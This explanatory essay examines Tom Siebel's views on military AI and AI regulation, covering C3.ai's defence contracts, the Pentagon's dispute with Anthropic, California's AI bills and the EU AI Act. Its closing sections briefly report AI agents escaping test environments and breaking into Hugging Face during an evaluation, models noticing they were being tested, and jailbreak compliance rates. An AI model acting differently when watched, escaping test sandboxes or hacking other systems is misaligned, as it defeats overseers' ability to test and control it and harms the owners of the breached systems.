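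The Defense Innovation Unit reported that unscheduled maintenance fell by as much as 28%. That is the best case from a small fleet of 40 aircraft, but it's a good result for the price. Contracts for the C-5 transport and several fighters followed.

Siebel's larger claims are harder to believe. In late 2018 he proposed putting the whole Air Force fleet on the system, and said the Air Force secretary's staff thought this could make 40% more aircraft available. Defense News could not confirm the figure, and reported that about 30% of aircraft were unable to deploy on a given day. Raising availability by 40% from 70% would bring it to 98%, which would leave almost no aircraft out of service, even for planned overhauls.

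By 2024 he was telling Runtime that one of C3.ai's systems could get 25% more aircraft into the air, which would still mean raising the share fit to fly from 70% to about 88%. Across the whole Air Force fleet, that share was lower in 2024 than in 2018. Old aircraft and parts shortages explain much of the decline, and the share might have been even lower without the software.

The Air Force evidently thinks the system, which it calls PANDA, is useful. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on its contract with C3.ai, which runs to 2029, from $100 million to $450 million. That is the most the Air Force can order, so C3.ai may receive much less.

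C3.ai also works on logistics. Siebel's example is moving supplies through a war zone, where planners must quickly find new routes as ports and shipping lanes become unavailable. Closer to combat, C3.ai has simulated the flight paths of hypersonic missiles for the Missile Defense Agency. Such simulations help in designing defences against the missiles, which is different from choosing targets. In December 2021 the company announced an agreement that let the Defense Department buy up to $500 million of its software over five years.

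C3.ai gains from the spending that Siebel urges, so buyers of its shares had good reason to favor a larger military AI budget. He made his appeal to the Biden administration on 9 December 2020, in an interview about the company's listing, hours after its shares began trading.

### Who pulls the trigger?

Siebel's one firm limit on military AI is that weapons should not decide for themselves when to fire. On the podcast he said that "the machine should not be pulling the trigger" and that such weapons would lead "to a really bad place very quickly". He told Kahn that C3.ai was happy to supply the armed forces as long as a human remains "in the loop" of any system it helps to deploy.

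How much a human in the loop protects anyone depends on what that human does. Siebel told Defense News that AI can lock onto a target 1,000 times faster than a person. An officer who must approve targets at anything like that speed can't examine them properly. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target that an AI system suggested in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

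Siebel also underestimated how quickly targeting software would spread. In 2019 he dismissed Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage, as "a silly little trivial prototype". By February 2024 the American military was using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

By 2023 he expected his own limit to fail. He told Fortune India that AI would play a central role in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and would make decisions "without human intervention". He didn't say which countries would do this, but in 2020 he had expected China to. He thought then that Chinese autonomous weapons would sometimes make mistakes that killed thousands or even millions of people, and that the government would hide those mistakes.

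He contrasted this with the Pentagon, where he said "everybody stays away" from such weapons. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, doesn't ban them. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so it is looser than Siebel's rule.

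In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. For instance, the definition included only weapons that nobody could switch off. That supports some of Siebel's suspicion. However, in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although no inspections back up their statement, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that China accepts no limits.

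### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The contrast weakened further in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

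Two of three appeal judges upheld that decision in September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation. Commanders have good reason to worry about software that may refuse an order during a battle.

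Anthropic's position is that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

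Meanwhile, the government has had trouble giving up Claude. In July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

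The Pentagon may simply have objected to a supplier's veto, so none of this proves that it wanted to build weapons that fire without a human decision. But the company insisted on the limit that Siebel had credited to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon excluded the company for doing so.

In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) defends the Pentagon with an argument much like Siebel's. He says that restrictions by private firms slow the United States down and create openings for China, and that elected officials and military leaders should set the rules. He has a point about who should decide, but it would be stronger if Congress had passed a law on autonomous weapons. At present, "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the Pentagon itself.

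Siebel's human-in-the-loop condition is close to Anthropic's limit on weapons, but he describes his condition as a rule about what C3.ai will build. Anthropic wrote its limit into the contract and tried to hold the customer to it.

### Could an enemy switch off the power?

Siebel's main fear about cyberwar is an attack on the power grid. He has claimed that such an attack could kill nine in ten Americans, and that Russia could shut the grid down within an hour.

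The nine-in-ten figure came up at a congressional hearing in 2008, when Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel in which an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion destroys the grid and 90% of Americans die within a year. The chairman of a government commission on such attacks replied that this was in the right range, though he said nobody had experience of such a loss. The figure is therefore a guess about what would follow a nuclear explosion high above the country and about a year without electricity.

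Ordinary blackouts are far less deadly. The one in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had it back within two days. Anderson and Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Deaths would rise steeply if an outage lasted for weeks, as water, fuel and medicine ran out. To cause an outage that long, hackers would have to do lasting damage to equipment across the country.

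In December 2015, Russia hacked Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. American intelligence agencies judged in 2019 that Russia could disrupt a local electricity network in the United States for at least a few hours. Cutting power to the whole country would be much harder, because the American grid is split into three largely separate networks and run by thousands of companies.

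Siebel's underlying worry is still reasonable, and it also applies to China. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside the systems of some infrastructure operators for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis.

### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if no race exists. People who believe that coming second would be ruinous will skip safety tests to save time. They will also treat critics at home as helping the enemy, and rivals who hear this talk will speed up too.

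Kennedy, Siebel's model of leadership, campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Siebel's $70 billion figure could mislead people in the same way.

Siebel could reply that China is competing whether or not Americans talk about it. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and an American president who ignored that would be reckless. This is a good argument for spending money on research and defences, but a weaker one for calling the contest a war, because governments at war rarely agree on safety rules, and both countries would suffer from an AI accident that neither intended. Kennedy negotiated with the Soviet Union while competing with it. In 1963,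 during the race to the Moon, he agreed to a hotline with Moscow and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

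## How does he want AI regulated?

Siebel wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and data, but he doesn't want officials to inspect the AI itself. "If government does not regulate, we will be sorry," he said on a *Fortune* podcast (Moore, 2020, *This A.I. CEO says if governments don’t regulate technology, we will live*). He also called California's plan for a board to oversee the most expensive AI models "just whacked" (Confino, 2024, *Tom Siebel*).

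He already held both opinions in about 2019. In TechRadar's *AI systems are a threat*, he said that governments could and needed to protect privacy, but he called the idea of agencies regulating AI algorithms "just crazy". Around the same time he told an audience at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, that Europe did not over-regulate privacy and that its data protection law, the GDPR, was "a very good idea". He admitted, "I don't know what the answer is", but thought governments had a legitimate role in protecting privacy.

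His tone on regulation has varied more than his position. He once told CNBC that social media regulators would have to "step up their game and do their job". In his early 2026 conversation for the Hoover Institution, he praised limited government and the American habit of keeping "government in its place", but didn't discuss AI law.

### The laws he would pass

In 2024 Siebel told Runtime that the law should forbid using data to perpetuate social bias, spread a public health hazard or interfere in democratic processes. He told Confino that it should also be illegal to publish AI models that could facilitate crimes or that collect personal information about users. The courts and the Department of Justice would enforce these laws, and he said no new agencies were needed.

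His most detailed proposal is a right to be forgotten, which would legally entitle people to have an organisation delete data about them. A social media company would have 24 hours to delete everything. If it didn't, he told Runtime, the government should jail the chief executive, and "you only have to do that one time". He asked why there was no such law. The United States has no general federal one, but Californians have had a right to delete much of their data since 2020. Companies normally have 45 days to comply in California and a month under the EU's GDPR.

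Engineers can delete a photo album within a day, at least outside the backups. Removing the photos' influence from a model trained on them is harder, because the model has no separate record of each photo.

American law sometimes punishes chief executives for what their companies fail to do. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse. He paid a fine of $250. But the case depended on inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who had found the rats and warned him. Similarly, a user who asks a social network to delete her data can't check its databases herself, so someone would have to do it for her. In Europe, public data protection authorities do that job, so the law Siebel praised also relies on agencies.

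Free speech is another obstacle, as he acknowledged to TechRadar. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing, because it burdened speech. "Interfering in democratic processes" would be even harder to define, since every campaign tries to change votes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive AI content in elections, one of them on free speech grounds.

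Siebel wants to outlaw the use of data to perpetuate bias, though Kell (2023), in *AI and ethics*, quoted him calling bias "unfixable" after hundreds of years of Western history. The two views are compatible, because a law can forbid biased decisions without curing society of bias. American employment law has forbidden them for decades, partly by comparing results between groups. If an employer promotes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is half the men's, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below four-fifths as evidence of discrimination. The employer must then show that its method is necessary for the job.

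That comparison doesn't require anyone to explain how the method works, so it could be used on the military promotion system Siebel refused to build. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

### Why he rejects inspectors

Siebel told TechRadar that "nobody can draw that line" between a computer algorithm and AI. He also thinks there are far too many algorithms to inspect. He told Runtime that an FDA for algorithms is impossible because developers produce millions of them a year.

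His main argument is that nobody understands the models. He told Confino that if the scientists who built a neural network can't work out how it functions, a government official can't either. He said reviews would take "approximately forever" and slow research down. In 2023 he raised similar objections to a review by independent experts. He thought it would become political and that some developers would ignore it.

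The first two arguments are weak. Lawmakers can draw a line by size, as the EU does when it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The exact number is arbitrary, but laws already use arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. Only a few companies train models that large, so inspectors wouldn't have millions of models to review.

The FDA also reviews algorithms already. Mayo Clinic Platform notes that the FDA has approved hundreds of medical devices that use AI. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is a fairly light check. The FDA examines these products because of their medical use, which is close to what Siebel recommends. Rob Thomas of IBM likewise said in Kell's article that regulation should cover uses of AI and not its development.

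Siebel's proposed laws on data use have the advantage that courts would not have to decide what counts as AI. A ban on setting insurance rates by predicted disease, for example, would apply equally to a neural network and a spreadsheet. His proposed ban on publishing dangerous AI models would require a legal distinction between AI and other software, which he says nobody can draw.

### Altman, Pichai and Musk

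On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a US or global agency to regulate AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Siebel told Runtime that executives who made such requests were "lying through their teeth", because they knew nobody could inspect the algorithms. In Axios' *C3.ai's Siebel says AI will anoint new tech giants*, he said Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai were "playing rope-a-dope" with Congress, a reference to the boxing tactic of leaning on the ropes and letting an opponent tire himself out.

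Later events give Siebel some support. OpenAI opposed California's bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". So his 2023 request did OpenAI little harm. Altman may still have meant it at the time, and he had asked for licences only for the most capable models, not for millions of algorithms. Many critics instead suspected that he wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors, which would make sense only if he expected the agency to work.

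Siebel distrusts Elon Musk's calls for regulation too. TechRadar reported that he considered Musk's proposal to regulate algorithms a publicity stunt. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most advanced models for at least six months. Siebel called the pause "kind of wacky", since China, Russia and the universities would carry on. "Well played, Elon," he told Axios, pointing out that Musk had meanwhile been "furiously working away" on his own model, Grok, which came out that November.

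The timing does look bad, because Musk had set up his AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. But in August 2024 he publicly supported California's bill, which would have applied to xAI's largest models, and he had little reason to do that if he only wanted to slow his rivals down.

### Newsom's order and Europe's law

Siebel praised the executive order on generative AI that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 6 September 2023. In Fox Business' *CEO backs Gov. Newsom's 'unusual' executive order to study AI's risk*, he called it "cogent, thoughtful, concise, productive". The host was surprised to hear this from someone the state might regulate. Siebel answered that "there is no regulation on A.I. companies" in the order. It directed state agencies to study the technology's risks and benefits and find ways to use it.

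C3.ai sells AI to state governments, so the order could also bring it customers. Siebel later gave Runtime the example of call centres in states like California that answer questions about health insurance. By his account, an average call takes 41 minutes, 39 of them on hold, and about 80% of the answers are wrong. He said generative AI could give the right answer in about two minutes.

He was much harder on the EU's AI Act. In 2023 he told Fortune India that the draft was 58 pages long and "nearly incomprehensible", even to experts, and would cause years or decades of litigation. In the same answer he said regulation was needed. The final law, passed in 2024, is more than twice as long as the draft he described.

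Much of the EU's AI Act, though, regulates uses. Since February 2025 it has banned several forms of social scoring and harmful manipulation, as well as predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime. Siebel has warned about all three. The act classes AI used to decide promotions or to price health and life insurance as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. His complaint about complexity is better supported. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

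### California's two bills

SB 1047, the bill Siebel called "whacked", was a 2024 proposal by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power. It dealt with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down critical infrastructure.

A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a catastrophe and take reasonable care to prevent one. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued the developer. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, including experts on AI and security.

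Siebel wrongly told Confino that developers would have to submit their models to this board and wait for its judgement. Wiener's spokesman replied that no model needed approval from the board or any other regulator. Developers would report on their own compliance, and the board would approve guidance, rules for auditors and changes to the threshold.

Siebel also said, "We're going to criminalize science," but legislators had removed the bill's criminal penalties in August, a month before he spoke. His own plan would make it a crime to publish certain models, so it comes closer to criminalizing science than the bill did.

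He had a stronger case about the burden on companies. Safety plans, audits and detailed records take time, and an uncertain legal duty can make a careful company hold back a useful model. The bill probably would not have covered C3.ai, because it relies on other companies' language models. Confino reported that the bill divided people in unexpected ways. Nancy Pelosi and the Trump-supporting investor Marc Andreessen opposed it, while Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

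Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Part of his reasoning resembled Siebel's. He objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It leaves out the board, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, so it avoids most of what Siebel disliked. New York's governor signed a similar law in December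 2025, but it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

### Can anyone test a model that nobody can explain?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. London also argued that carefully testing whether an AI system works can matter more than explaining how it works.

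Siebel accepted the principle when he told SiliconANGLE that he didn't mind an unexplainable network for identifying aircraft. In 2023, he could think of only one possible example of a regulation that had done much good, thalidomide, and it weakens his case. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the drug's approval from 1960 because its maker's evidence of safety was too thin. In other countries, it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Scientists didn't begin to understand how until 2010, so Kelsey made the right decision when nobody could explain the drug's effects.

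Government officials now test language models in the same spirit. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its testers could measure how the models responded without knowing why they responded that way. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

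But language models are harder to test than drugs. A drug has a few approved uses, while people can ask a chatbot for almost anything. Some models have also written during safety tests that they seemed to be under evaluation, and a model could pass by behaving well only when it expects a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation.

The independent evaluator METR ran into these limits in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

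Siebel told Confino that there was "no way" agencies could look at algorithms and "ensure that they're safe". He is right if "ensure" means "guarantee". But the DeepSeek evaluation shows that inspectors can catch some dangerous models, which may be worth doing even if they can't guarantee that the rest are safe.

His own proposed ban on publishing models that "could facilitate crimes" would also require someone to judge models. Any capable chatbot can help write a fraudulent email, so a court would have to decide how much help is too much. Both sides would call experts to test the model, but if an agency's specialists can't judge it, a jury can't either.

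### Waiting for the lawsuit

Siebel could answer that a court has an easier task than an inspector, because it examines one thing that went wrong instead of having to think of everything that might. A court can also order a company to hand over its internal records and make its staff testify under oath.

California is now trying something close to this. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case requires no new inspectorate, and a large judgment against OpenAI would be a warning to every other developer. But to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, the court will probably have to hear what tests and precautions a careful company would have used, which is much the same thing an inspector would have asked about before July.

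The suit came four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. A speaker hosted by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, warned that laws matter only if someone enforces them, and that the largest AI companies can pay lawyers to argue that a given rule doesn't cover their product. Siebel's threat of jail might be a stronger deterrent than a fine. Even so, punishment works best for breaches that are easy to prove and possible to repair, such as an ignored deletion request. A jail sentence couldn't undo the deaths from an attack with a biological weapon, and the developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

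The EU can act earlier, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Siebel considers inspecting models in this way impossible, and the Commission has barely begun to do it. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had already disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so these investigations, too, would come after the event. Some lawyers already argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers those tests, which is the sort of dispute Siebel predicted.
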